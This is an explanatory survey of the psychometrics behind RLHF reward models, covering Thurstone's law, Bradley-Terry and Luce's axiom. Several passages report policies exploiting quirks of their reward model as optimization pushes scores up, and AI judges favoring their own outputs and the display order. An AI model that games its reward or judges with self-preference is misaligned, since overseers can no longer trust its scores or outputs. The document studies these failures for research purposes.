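# When one reward score can stand for human raters: lessons from the psychometrics of paired comparison

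## Paired comparisons and the reward models built from them

In a paired comparison, a rater sees two options and says which is better. Psychologists have used these judgments since the 1920s to measure things for which no instrument exists, such as the seriousness of crimes, and they and statisticians have built models that turn many comparisons into a numerical scale. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now collect large numbers of paired comparisons and train their models on them. The usual procedure assumes that each response to a prompt has a single hidden score, called a scalar reward, and that these scores account for raters' choices in all comparisons among the responses.

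Developers need a scalar reward of this kind mainly when a program can't check the answer, as it could with a sum or a piece of code. Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* gives the example of deciding which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish is better. To judge the poems, a developer has to ask a person or another AI model.

### One annotation task

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, follows a single comparison from PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on many language models. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. Flan-T5-XXL answers only with the name Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 answers that the president is Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and adds that political positions change and it is good to check a recent source. The rater prefers GPT-4's response. The training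 file records the comparison as a triple, usually written (x, y_w, y_l), which contains the prompt, the winning response and the losing response.

A triple doesn't record why the rater preferred one response to the other. GPT-4's response was correct, longer and more cautious, and any of these qualities could have influenced the choice. The bare triple also omits who the rater was, how sure the rater felt and which response appeared first on the screen.

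Some of the loss is deliberate. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), an early account of the method from the AI company Anthropic, crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model and, at each turn, chose the more helpful and honest of two responses. In a separate task, they tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the more harmful response. The interface recorded the strength of each preference on a scale that, as Lambert notes, had eight points and no middle, so workers always had to lean one way. Bai and colleagues discarded the comparisons at the weakest setting and weighted the rest equally, so a mild preference that was kept counts as much as an overwhelming one.

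For OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) instead had about 40 contractors rank four to nine responses at a time. As *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes, they then broke each ranking into all of its pairs, so nine responses gave 36 comparisons. Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare models, has let them declare a tie. Models train on all of these judgments as paired comparisons, though the raters' tasks differed somewhat. The two company papers are old, but few developers publish both their human preference data and how they collected it, so much of what outsiders know about the task still comes from accounts like these.

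### From stored choices to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to use the triples. Developers usually start from a language model that has already learned to follow instructions by imitating good examples, then build a second network, the reward model. Lambert's textbook chapter *Reward Modeling* describes the common design. Developers take a language model, attach a small layer that converts its internal representation of the whole text into a single number, and adjust the network until the chosen response in each triple tends to score higher than the rejected one. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, converts the gap between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers the higher-scoring response, and a wider gap gives a higher probability. Because the predictions depend only on these gaps, adding five points to every response's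 score doesn't change them. Ouyang and colleagues could therefore shift their scores so that the human-written demonstrations averaged zero.

The next stage trains the language model itself, which is called the policy in this role. A policy is a probability distribution over the possible responses to a prompt. The policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. No human takes part in this loop, so the reward model stands in for the raters, including on responses unlike any they compared.

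Developers therefore add a penalty for straying. For each response the training program compares the probability that the policy now gives it with the probability that the starting model gave it, takes the logarithm of the ratio, multiplies by a constant β and subtracts the result from the reward:

reward − β · log( policy's probability / starting model's probability )

If the policy has become eight times as likely as the starting model to write some response, the log ratio is about 2.1, and with β at 0.1 the response loses 0.21 points. The average log ratio over the policy's own responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another, which is zero when the two are identical. The penalty keeps the policy writing the kinds of responses on which the reward model is likely to be accurate, and stops it from just repeating a few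 answers.

The developer chooses how strong the penalty is. Bai and colleagues set the constant at 0.001 and saw divergences that were typically below 100, so the penalty typically lowered the policy's reward by less than a tenth of a point. On their scale, a lead of a tenth of a point raises the chance of winning a comparison from 50% to 52.5%. They suspected that the penalty was unnecessary.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), drops the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the triples. It keeps the scoring assumption. A response's score is now the same log ratio multiplied by β, and the Bradley-Terry formula still links the scores to the choices.

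DPO and RLHF do not always behave alike in practice. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the starting model strongly favors the rejected response, DPO can steadily improve on its own objective while the policy still gives that response the higher probability. The ideal RLHF policy can also favor the rejected response, because the KL penalty keeps it close to the same starting model. Neither method guarantees that the trained model will favor the response the rater chose, even when the scores are right.

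### Three claims inside one number

"One score per response" sounds like a single assumption. It contains at least three, and they can fail separately.

For one score to represent a rater's preferences, the rater's choices must fit one scale, so a rater who usually picks A over B and B over C must also usually pick A over C. The rater must also have a preference to report. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that raters often lack one, since people readily answer questions on which they have no opinion, or make one up on the spot from cues in the question. In two RLHF datasets, they found inconsistency that leaned in particular directions, whereas carelessness alone would have produced random inconsistency. Filtering out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.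 Some of this large effect may come from the filter changing who is left in the pool as well as how reliable they are.

Another claim is that different raters share the scale. Each rater could be perfectly consistent and still rank the responses differently from the others. The standard formula can't represent such differences because, as Liu and colleagues point out, it gives every rater the same choice probabilities. Raters certainly disagree. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

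But agreement rates alone are not enough to distinguish noise from real differences of taste. The scoring model is probabilistic, so two raters with identical scales will still sometimes disagree on close calls. If every rater independently picked the higher-scoring response 84% of the time, any two of them would agree on about 73% of pairs, which is roughly the rate OpenAI found.

Ouyang and colleagues ran a better test by dividing their labelers into five groups, training reward models on four and predicting the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the group left out, compared with 72.4% on labelers whose choices were in the training data. So most of what the reward models learned carried over to new people. But OpenAI had picked these people with a screening test and trained them on the task, and a random sample of users might have much less in common.

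The remaining claim is that the scale stays the same when the presentation changes or when other options appear alongside. For AI judges, the claim about presentation often fails. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports that the order of the texts decided a judge's choice on 8% to 84% of items, with a median of 40%. When order made no difference to its choice, one judge, Llama 3.1 70B, chose its own product descriptions 83% of the time. Over all trials the figure was 63%, because order decided 72% of the product-description items.

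A scalar reward can still be used when the judges have a known bias of this kind. *DIAL* (2026) gives each AI judge an extra term for display order, which keeps the order effect out of the scores. This works only if display order varies enough across comparisons to separate the order effect from the scores, and a data format with just the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response does not record that order.

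The effect of the other options is harder to see in the data. InstructGPT's labelers ranked up to nine responses side by side, but the reward model treats each pair as if the labelers had seen only those two. If a weak response made a similar but stronger one look good, the scores would include that effect with no sign of it.

A scale can pass on all three counts and still not measure quality. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) is a theoretical study of raters who look closely at some comparisons and fall back on habit in others. It shows that Bradley-Terry scores can perfectly fit a habit such as favoring familiar formats or concise answers. The scores then describe the habit accurately, and the habit can outweigh what the rater would have chosen on reflection.

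### Predicting choices and maximizing a score

A reward model is first trained to predict raters' choices, and a policy is then trained to maximize the model's score. Predicting choices well does not guarantee that the score is a good target for the policy.

Even when the scores correctly predict raters' choices, a policy trained on them may not reflect those choices. Suppose raters choose response A over response B 55% of the time, and A's score is just enough higher to predict that split. A policy that maximizes the score with no penalty will always write A, even though raters preferred B 45% of the time. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) discuss this outcome as preference collapse in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of training methods. With a KL penalty, the policy still writes B some of the time, but how often depends on β and the starting model, and may not match the raters' 55-45 split.

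In practice the scores contain errors, and maximizing them favors responses that are scored too high. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons was very well calibrated on responses like those in its training data. When its scores implied that raters would prefer one response 80% of the time, they did so at about that rate. The researchers also wrote some harder cases by hand. In one, a user asks how US presidential elections work. In the better answer, the assistant admits it doesn't know and suggests a web search. The worse answer is fluent but contains errors, such as a total of 270 electors (there are 538). The reward model scored the fluent answer far higher. Human-written text was unlike its training data, which may explain the mistake, but a policy strongly optimized to raise its score will also produce text unlike that data.

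Bai and colleagues then measured the drift. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, trained policies against one and scored them with the other. The two reward models gave similar scores early on. After about 150,000 training samples their scores diverged, and the model used for training gave the higher ones. Both models were trained on comparisons from the same pool of workers and could share the same errors, so the true gap may well have been wider.

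*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a review, describes a later experiment by Gao and colleagues that mapped the pattern in more detail. As the policy moved away from its starting point, they tracked its scores from two reward models, the one used in training and a reference model that took no part in it. The gap between the two scores measures how far the policy is exploiting quirks of its reward model. Typically the first score keeps climbing while the second peaks and then falls.

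The reward model that ranks responses most accurately is not necessarily the best one to train on. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, tested this by training four small language models against each of 13 reward models. A reward model's accuracy in ranking responses correlated only weakly with the improvement it produced. The correlation was below 0.4 even for accuracy measures the researchers had designed for the purpose, and in some settings it was negative.

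Their theory suggests that this happens because an error about a response the policy almost never produces does little damage, and some errors help. In one simulation, the best response had a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1. With these correct rewards, the policy came to favor the mediocre response and stalled there. When the researchers incorrectly lowered the mediocre response's reward to −1, the policy learned the best response without stalling. Accuracy on held-out comparisons is still useful, but it is weak evidence of how a policy trained with the reward model will behave.

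### What different kinds of evidence can show

Four kinds of research bear on whether one score is enough, and each has a blind spot.

Theory can establish what a scalar reward requires of raters' choices and what a fitted score will converge to when those requirements fail, but not whether actual raters meet them. For example, *Attention Limited Reward Learning* gives an exact condition for a Bradley-Terry reward to exist and notes that practitioners fit one whether or not the condition holds.

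Laboratory experiments can give the same person the same choice many times and change one feature at a time, which makes them the cleanest test of an individual's consistency. The options are usually simple, such as gambles or consumer products, so applying the findings to choices between two long chatbot answers needs justification.

Analyses of preference datasets use the real prompts and raters, and they can reveal disagreement and inconsistency across many comparisons. But where each pair has only one label, nobody can tell whether an odd choice was a slip, a different taste or a true violation of the scale.

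Training experiments come closest to testing what developers care about, which is whether a different way of modeling preferences produces a better policy. Their results depend on the starting model, the algorithm, and the grader. In the main experiments by Shang and colleagues, the "ground truth" was itself a reward model that gave each response one score.

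## How Thurstone, Bradley and Terry, and Luce turn comparisons into a scale

The idea of a hidden score in reward models comes from Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago. Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) starts from the fact that people are inconsistent. Someone who compares the same two samples of handwriting may prefer one today and the other tomorrow.

Thurstone proposed that a rater's impression of a sample's quality varies from one look to the next. The center of these impressions is the sample's scale value, which corresponds to the score in a reward model. Their standard deviation is the sample's discriminal dispersion, which is large for an ambiguous sample. In a comparison, the rater picks the sample that seems better at that moment, so the one with the lower scale value sometimes wins.

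### The law and its five cases

Suppose options 1 and 2 have scale values S₁ and S₂, and their impressions follow normal distributions with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. Let r be the correlation between the two impressions within a single comparison. The difference between the impressions is then also normal, with mean S₁ − S₂ and standard deviation √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂). The rater picks option 1 whenever the difference is positive, so

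P(1≻2) = Φ( (S₁ − S₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Now let x₁₂ be the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the observed proportion: 0 for 50%, 0.52 for 70%, 1.28 for 90%. Solving for the distance between the options gives Thurstone's law:

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ · √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

The correlation r can be positive, as when a rater in a generous mood sees both samples as better than usual, or negative, as when a good sample makes the other look worse.

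For a single observer, Thurstone defined the scale as the spacing that makes the impressions normally distributed. The normal distribution was therefore part of his definition, not an assumption about the mind. He thought experiments could test this definition, since the spacing calculated from one item should agree with the spacing calculated from another. He also suggested trying other distributions, such as a triangular one.

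The full law has more unknowns than data if every pair has its own correlation. Thurstone therefore described five cases with progressively stronger assumptions. Case I has one correlation for all pairs and needs at least five items, which supply ten proportions for nine unknowns. Case II extends the law from one observer to a group whose members each judge a pair once. Case III sets the correlation to zero, and Case IV adds that the dispersions are nearly equal, which makes the equation linear. Case V makes them exactly equal. With the shared dispersion as the unit of measurement, the square root becomes √2 and the law shrinks to

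S₁ − S₂ = 1.4142 · x₁₂

Thurstone recommended Case V for "rather coarse scaling" and expected the Case IV equation to be the most useful. Case V doesn't need a correlation of zero. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, proves that a correlation common to all pairs only changes the unit, so the predictions stay the same.

The assumption of equal dispersions matters much more. Thurstone's example in *Equally Often Noticed Differences* has three samples, A, B and C, in which B's dispersion is one and a half times A's and C's is one and a half times B's. B lies one of A's standard deviations above A, and C lies one of B's standard deviations above B. Raters then prefer B to A 71% of the time and C to B 71% of the time. Case V would therefore make the two distances equal, although the distance from B to C is 50% larger. Comparing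 C with A would hardly reveal the mistake, because the full law predicts that raters prefer C about 84% of the time and Case V predicts 87%. Thurstone's 1932 paper *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* gave a way to estimate the dispersions and a criterion for choosing between Case III and Case V.

RLHF is closest to Case V applied to a group, which Thurstone used in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, where each person judged each pair once. He thought the extension to groups was safe as long as prejudices for or against particular features of the items did not split the group. He also required the experimenter to choose an attribute before measuring it. Thurstone (1929) wrote in *The Measurement of Psychological Value* that a single measurement can't describe a person completely, just as counting a table's legs can't describe the table completely. A rater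 asked which of two chatbot responses is "better" isn't given a specific attribute to judge, and must weigh accuracy, length and tone against one another.

### A three-item scale by hand

Suppose raters compare each pair of three responses, A, B and C, 100 times. They choose A over B 70 times, B over C 60 times and A over C 80 times. You build a Case V scale by converting each proportion to its x value, averaging each row, and multiplying by 1.4142. The last column shows the results plus a constant that sets C to zero.

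| | against A | against B | against C | Row mean | × 1.4142 | Scale value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.524 | 0.842 | 0.455 | 0.644 | 1.16 |
| B | −0.524 | 0 | 0.253 | −0.090 | −0.128 | 0.39 |
| C | −0.842 | −0.253 | 0 | −0.365 | −0.516 | 0 |

The averaging is necessary because the three pairs don't quite agree. Separately, they put A 0.74 above B, B 0.36 above C, and A 1.19 above C, but 0.74 and 0.36 add up to only 1.10. The row means are the scale values that fit the three differences best by least squares. The resulting scale predicts that A beats B 71% of the time, B beats C 61%, and A beats C 79%, each within about a percentage point of the data.

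### The Bradley-Terry model

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952, unaware that the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had proposed it in the 1920s for rating chess players. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, a handbook chapter, traces his own interest to tests of taste and smell, where no natural measuring scale exists. The model gives each option a positive number π, its worth, and sets

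P(i≻j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

Bradley and Terry reached this formula by generalizing roughly from the case of two options. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, collect about two dozen other ways to derive it. One of the shortest, due to the statistician I. J. Good, assumes that odds multiply. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, then A must beat C at 6 to 1, or about 86% of the time.

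The formula follows in a few steps. Pick any option as a reference and let sᵢ be the logarithm of the odds that option i beats it. Multiplying odds means adding their logarithms, so the log odds that i beats j are the log odds of i against the reference plus those of the reference against j, which is sᵢ − sⱼ. Turning log odds back into a probability gives

P(i≻j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ)) = σ(sᵢ − sⱼ)

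where σ now stands for the logistic function. This is the worth formula again, with sᵢ = log πᵢ.

To estimate the scores, a statistician looks for the values that make the observed choices most probable. If cᵢⱼ counts how often i beat j, and the judgments are independent, the logarithm of that probability, the log-likelihood, is

log L = Σ cᵢⱼ · log σ(sᵢ − sⱼ)

plus a term that doesn't involve the scores. The sum runs over every ordered pair. Setting its derivative to zero for each option gives a simple condition: the number of wins that the model expects for an option must equal the number it actually had. In the example above, A won 150 of its 200 comparisons, B won 90 and C won 60. The scores that satisfy the condition are 1.33 for A, 0.44 for B and 0 for C. They predict win rates of 71%, 61% and 79%, the same as Case V to the nearest point, and in both models B lies about a third of the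 way from C to A.

The likelihood depends only on differences between scores, so the data determine the scores only up to an added constant. Statisticians choose the zero point by convention, for example by setting one option's score to zero or making the scores sum to zero.

The model needs far fewer parameters than a separate probability for each pair. Nine responses form 36 pairs but need only eight free scores, since one score can be set to zero by convention. This also lets the model predict comparisons that nobody has made. In a taste test that Bradley analyzes, people compared four versions of a product, but never the third with the fourth. From the other five pairs, the model estimates that they would have preferred the third to the fourth about 62% of the time. Because the model had only three free scores to fit five observed proportions, it could have fit poorly, but a test of fit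 found no sign that it did.

Bradley reports that the model usually fits well in food and consumer testing. When it didn't fit, he often found that one product had a characteristic the others lacked, which may have swayed the comparisons involving that product. A small example from the 1952 paper shows the kind of split group that worried Thurstone. Two judges compared roast pork from pigs on three diets. One judge chose the first diet in one of its ten comparisons, and the other chose it in seven of ten. The pooled data showed no clear preference among the diets, but a separate test showed that the judges disagreed.

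### The reward-model loss

In RLHF each triple (x, y_w, y_l) records one win, so it adds one term to the log-likelihood. The reward model, written r, replaces the table of separate scores. Training programs minimize a loss, so they flip the sign and take the average. The result, as *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives it, is

loss = − average of log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

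Suppose the network scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one. It then gives the rater's choice a probability of 88%, and the loss on that triple is 0.13. If it scores the chosen response 2 points below, the probability is 12% and the loss is 2.13. The strength of the correction equals the probability the network gave to the wrong outcome, so the second triple pushes the chosen response's score up relative to the rejected one's about seven times as hard as the first.

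What the data can support depends heavily on the network of comparisons. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modeling with Chatbot Arena, which at the time had 130 language models and more than 1.7 million comparisons. That is an average of over 26,000 comparisons for each model, which is plenty for estimating 130 separate scores. In a typical reward-modeling dataset, each response appears in only one comparison. If every response had its own free score, the likelihood would keep rising as each winner's score moved further above its loser's, so the best-fitting gap would be infinite. Nothing would connect the scores in one pair with those in another.

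A network can do better because similar responses get similar scores, so a comparison between two poems also affects the scores of other poems. Statisticians were already using measured features of the options to predict Bradley-Terry scores in the 1970s. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, a survey by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), treats reward models as a nonlinear version of this approach. Sun and colleagues prove that a standard type of network recovers the true differences in reward, given enough comparisons and a sufficiently smooth true reward. They assume that the Bradley-Terry formula correctly describes the choices.

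They also explain what the formula can mean when the comparisons come from many annotators. Each response has one true score for its prompt. Each annotator adds a personal bias to each score and picks the response with the higher total. The difference between the two biases must follow the same logistic distribution for every pair, so the model cannot represent a pair of responses that is unusually divisive. Apart from the noise distribution, this is Thurstone's model of a group of judges.

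The added constant can also differ from prompt to prompt, because both responses in a triple answer the same prompt and any amount added to the scores of all responses to that prompt cancels out. The comparisons therefore can't establish that a response scoring 3 on one prompt is better than a response scoring 2 on another. Only the network's tendency to treat similar prompts alike links the scales for different prompts. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* points out that purely relative scores also make it hard to set a threshold for an acceptable response.

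### Luce's axiom and Yellott's theorem

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce reached the same formula without mentioning impressions or noise. Luce's choice axiom concerns choices from sets of any size. Let P_T(i) be the probability of choosing i from a full set T, and P_S(i) the probability of choosing it from a smaller set S within T. The axiom requires

P_S(i) = P_T(i) / (sum of P_T(k) over all k in S)

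If people choose A, B and C with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, then they must choose A with a probability of 50/80, or 62.5%, if C is removed. C's share is divided between A and B in proportion to their original shares.

The ratio rule follows from the axiom. If we set vᵢ = P_T(i) for each option, the probability of choosing i from any set S is vᵢ divided by the sum of the v values in S. For a set of two, this is vᵢ / (vᵢ + vⱼ), the Bradley-Terry formula with v as the worth. Multiplying every v by the same positive constant leaves these probabilities unchanged. Since the scores are logarithms of v, this is the same as adding a constant to every score.

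Luce's axiom is stronger than the Bradley-Terry formula because it also constrains how people choose from larger sets. It requires the odds of choosing A over B to stay the same whatever other options are available. In the usual counterexample, travelers choose between a car and a red bus, and then a blue bus is added that is identical except for its color. The blue bus should take travelers mostly from the red bus, but the axiom implies that the car and the red bus lose the same proportion of their travelers.

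Eric Holman and A. A. J. Marley found that Luce's axiom holds in a Thurstone model if the impressions are independent and follow the double-exponential (Gumbel) distribution instead of the normal. The impression of option i can then be written as log vᵢ − log Yᵢ, where Yᵢ is a random waiting time with an exponential distribution and a mean of 1, because −log Yᵢ has the double-exponential distribution. The option with the smallest Yᵢ / vᵢ makes the largest impression. This ratio is also a random waiting time, like that of an alarm clock that rings at an average rate of vᵢ. When several such clocks run at once, the chance that clock i rings first is its rate divided by the sum of the rates, which is the ratio rule.

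Yellott asked whether any other kind of noise would do the same. For paired comparisons alone, some would. A Thurstone model with independent noise matches the axiom on pairs whenever the difference between two noise terms has a logistic distribution. Noise that is not double-exponential can also have logistic differences, though Yellott remarks that nobody would want to use the known example. If the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option, and an experiment measures choices from every subset of at least three options, only the double-exponential distribution matches the axiom. Yellott also conjectured that three options would always be enough to identify the noise distribution, but later found a counterexample. The theorem about the double-exponential distribution still holds.

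Yellott gave the double-exponential distribution a more intuitive basis than mathematical convenience. A person choosing one drink should presumably be as likely to pick coffee from a menu of one coffee, one tea and one milk as from a menu of ten identical servings of each. Among Thurstone models with independent noise, only the double-exponential version guarantees this. If each serving made its own normally distributed impression, the person would choose their favorite drink more often from the larger menu, because the highest of ten normal draws varies less than a single draw.

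The condition about three or more options is the important one for reward modeling. A dataset of pairs can support the Bradley-Terry formula without supporting Luce's claim about larger sets. Testing that claim requires choices from larger sets as well, and InstructGPT's developers discarded this kind of information when they broke each ranking into pairs. Few real datasets contain every pair, let alone every larger set. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, work out what the ratio rule implies when researchers have observed only some of the possible sets.

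### What the link function adds

Thurstone's Case V and the Bradley-Terry model differ only in the link function, the increasing function that turns a difference between scores into a choice probability. Case V uses the cumulative normal distribution, and Bradley-Terry uses the logistic function. In practice the two models usually give very similar results, as they did in one comparison Bradley cites, on tests of typewriter carbon paper. Any model with an increasing link satisfies a version of stochastic transitivity, an ordering condition on the choice probabilities.

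The logistic and normal links differ more when preferences are strong. Suppose raters prefer A to B 95% of the time and B to C 95% of the time. C should then beat A about once in 360 comparisons under the logistic link and about once in 2,000 under the normal link. Few preference datasets repeat a comparison often enough to tell the two apart.

A ranking gives only the order of the options. A link turns win rates into distances, which show how much better one option is than another. The distances depend on the link. With a logistic link, going from a 90% win rate to 95% takes 1.8 times as large an increase in score as going from 50% to 60%, compared with 1.4 times for a normal link.

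The three-item example shows how much a scale can depend on the link. Both models put B about a third of the way from C to A. The proportions alone show only that B is closer to C than to A, since raters separated A from B more reliably than B from C. With a suitable link, any position for B in the lower half of the range would fit all three proportions perfectly. More options would narrow the possible positions, because equal win rates have to mean equal distances everywhere on the scale. Yellott proves that two links allow exactly the same sets of pairwise probabilities only if one is a stretched or compressed version of the other. Enough accurate data could therefore determine the link's shape.

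Yamasaki (2026) estimates the link along with the scores in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*. The procedure starts with an ordinary link, such as the logistic, and fits the scores. It then holds the scores fixed and finds the nondecreasing link that best matches the observed win rates. Wherever a larger gap in scores goes with a lower win rate, it averages the conflicting rates, which leaves a flat stretch in the curve. It then refits the scores with the new link and repeats, and the error on the training data never increases.

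On simulated data and on results from football, baseball and tennis, the method could improve both predicted win rates and rankings. However, after the first round, the search for scores may stop at a solution that isn't the best. The fitted link can also give an outcome a probability of zero, which makes the usual logarithmic loss infinite if that outcome occurs. And because of the flat stretches, two options with different scores can have a predicted win rate of exactly 50%, so Yamasaki ranks the options by Borda score, their average predicted chance of beating the others. The method would need some adapting for reward models, because the sports data contain win rates for pairs of players or teams, while a typical preference dataset has one choice per pair of responses.

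### When the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the same order as the true reward, a property they call order consistency. In their view, the distances between scores don't have to be accurate. For example, squaring a set of positive scores changes the distances between them but keeps the responses in the same order.

This is clearly right for best-of-N sampling, in which the language model writes N responses to a prompt and the program keeps the one with the highest score. Sun and colleagues claim it for such sampling methods and for contextual bandits, a simple form of reinforcement learning with one decision per situation. They therefore consider Bradley-Terry optional. As an alternative, they train an ordinary classifier to predict from a single response whether it won its comparison, and use the classifier's log odds as the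 reward.

They also prove that a model whose ordering agrees closely enough with the annotators' choices will mostly agree with the true order too, provided that annotators are more accurate on pairs with larger differences in reward. The theorem applies only if the model matches more than 85% of the annotators' choices. When annotators disagree as much as InstructGPT's labelers did, no ordering can match more than about 84% of the choices on average, so the theorem would not cover labels that noisy. The argument that order is enough for best-of-N still holds.

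RLHF with a KL penalty depends on the sizes of the gaps between rewards as well as their order, because it weighs reward against distance from the starting model. The ideal policy multiplies the starting model's odds between two responses by e^(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in their rewards and β is the weight on the penalty. With β at 0.1, a gap of 0.2 multiplies the odds by about 7, and a gap of 0.4 multiplies them by about 55. Doubling β would undo a uniform doubling of the gaps, but no value of β can undo a change that stretches some gaps more than others.

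Distances between rewards also matter when rewards are averaged. Suppose three responses have rewards of 0, 1 and 3. A policy that writes the best response half the time and the worst half the time averages 1.5, which is higher than the average for a policy that always writes the middle one. If the middle reward were 2, the order would be the same, but always writing the middle response would give the higher average. Training one network on many prompts involves similar tradeoffs whenever improving the responses to some prompts makes the responses to others worse.

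## What a single scale requires, and what a fit recovers when the requirements fail

A Bradley-Terry fit returns scores for almost any comparison data, including data that no single scale could have produced. To interpret the scores, a developer needs to know which patterns of choice a single scale can reproduce and what scores the fit returns for other patterns.

### Stochastic transitivity

Someone with transitive preferences who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Real choices vary, so psychologists replaced this rule with conditions on choice probabilities. These conditions apply when the probabilities of choosing A over B and B over C are both at least 50%. Suppose they are 70% and 60%. Weak stochastic transitivity requires raters to choose A over C at least 50% of the time. Moderate stochastic transitivity requires at least 60%, the smaller of the two probabilities, and strong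 stochastic transitivity requires at least 70%, the larger. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) gives a slightly stricter moderate condition, in which the probability of choosing A over C must exceed the smaller of the other two unless all three are equal.

The strong condition implies the moderate one, which implies the weak one. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) shows that under the strong condition, a statistician can estimate the whole table of choice probabilities without assuming a link function, with an error that shrinks as the number of options grows. It also shows that when only the moderate or weak condition holds, the error of even the best method stays above a fixed constant.

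Scores guarantee strong stochastic transitivity if the same increasing link function converts score gaps into choice probabilities for every pair. When A scores above B and B above C, the gap between A and C is larger than either of the other gaps, so A is chosen over C with a higher probability than A over B or B over C. In Thurstone's model, the link is the same for every pair if the noise in each impression is independent and has the same distribution for every option. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) proves weak stochastic transitivity for models of this kind, and the argument about gaps extends this to the strong form.

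The strong condition can fail if the noise differs between options. Suppose the impressions are independent and normal, with means of 1 for A, 0 for B and −0.2 for C. The standard deviation is 0.5 for A and B but 2 for C, perhaps because C is a joke that some raters love and others hate. Raters choose A over B 92% of the time and B over C 54% of the time, but A over C only 72% of the time. C therefore beats A 28% of the time, while B beats A only 8% of the time, even though C has the lowest mean.

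The moderate condition holds in any model with normally distributed impressions, even correlated ones, because the standard deviation of the difference between A and C can't exceed the sum of the standard deviations for the other two pairs. The gap between A and C is therefore at least as large as the smaller of the other two gaps when each is divided by its own standard deviation. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) notes that most models of variable choice do not satisfy the strong condition and that many experiments contradict it.

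### The product rule

The Bradley-Terry model is more demanding still, because it fixes the third probability exactly. Because odds multiply under the model, raters who choose A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time must choose A over C 78% of the time. In general, any three options must satisfy

P(A≻B) · P(B≻C) · P(C≻A) = P(B≻A) · P(C≻B) · P(A≻C)

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the probabilities that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A have the same product as the probabilities that B beats A, C beats B and A beats C. Both products equal the product of the three items' worths divided by the product of the three pairwise sums of those worths. Equivalently, the log odds of A against B, B against C and C against A add up to zero.

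*Attention Limited Reward Learning* proves that a condition of this kind is sufficient as well as necessary. Suppose every choice probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, and a chain of comparisons connects any two responses. If the log odds around every loop of compared responses add up to zero, some set of Bradley-Terry scores reproduces all the choice probabilities exactly. When raters have compared every pair, checking loops of three is enough.

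Thurstone's Case V satisfies strong stochastic transitivity but breaks the product rule, though only slightly unless preferences are strong.

### Mixtures of orders

Choices can also vary because different raters, or one rater on different occasions, rank the options differently. In a mixture of orders, each choice follows some ranking without ties, and P(A≻B) is the total share of the rankings that put A above B. This mixture is equivalent to a random utility model, in which each option gets a randomly varying value and the highest value wins, where the noise can take any form as long as exact ties never occur.

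Every mixture of orders must satisfy the triangle inequality:

P(A≻B) + P(B≻C) − P(A≻C) ≤ 1

If 90% of the rankings put A above B and 90% put B above C, at least 80% must do both. Those rankings also put A above C, so P(A≻C) is at least 80%.

Neither the triangle inequality nor weak stochastic transitivity implies the other. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) shows this with two academic advisors who choose where to meet their students. One of them, Jim's advisor, chooses the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two-thirds of the time. This violates weak stochastic transitivity. But she teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the place closest to her classroom, so her ranking on any given day is transitive. Her choice probabilities also satisfy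 the triangle inequality, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 does not exceed 1.

Bob's advisor chooses the alumni center over the library 90% of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90%, and the alumni center over the coffee shop 70%. His majority choices form a single ranking, so they satisfy weak stochastic transitivity. But no mixture of rankings could produce his choices, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 is 1.1, and for a mixture this sum can't exceed 1.

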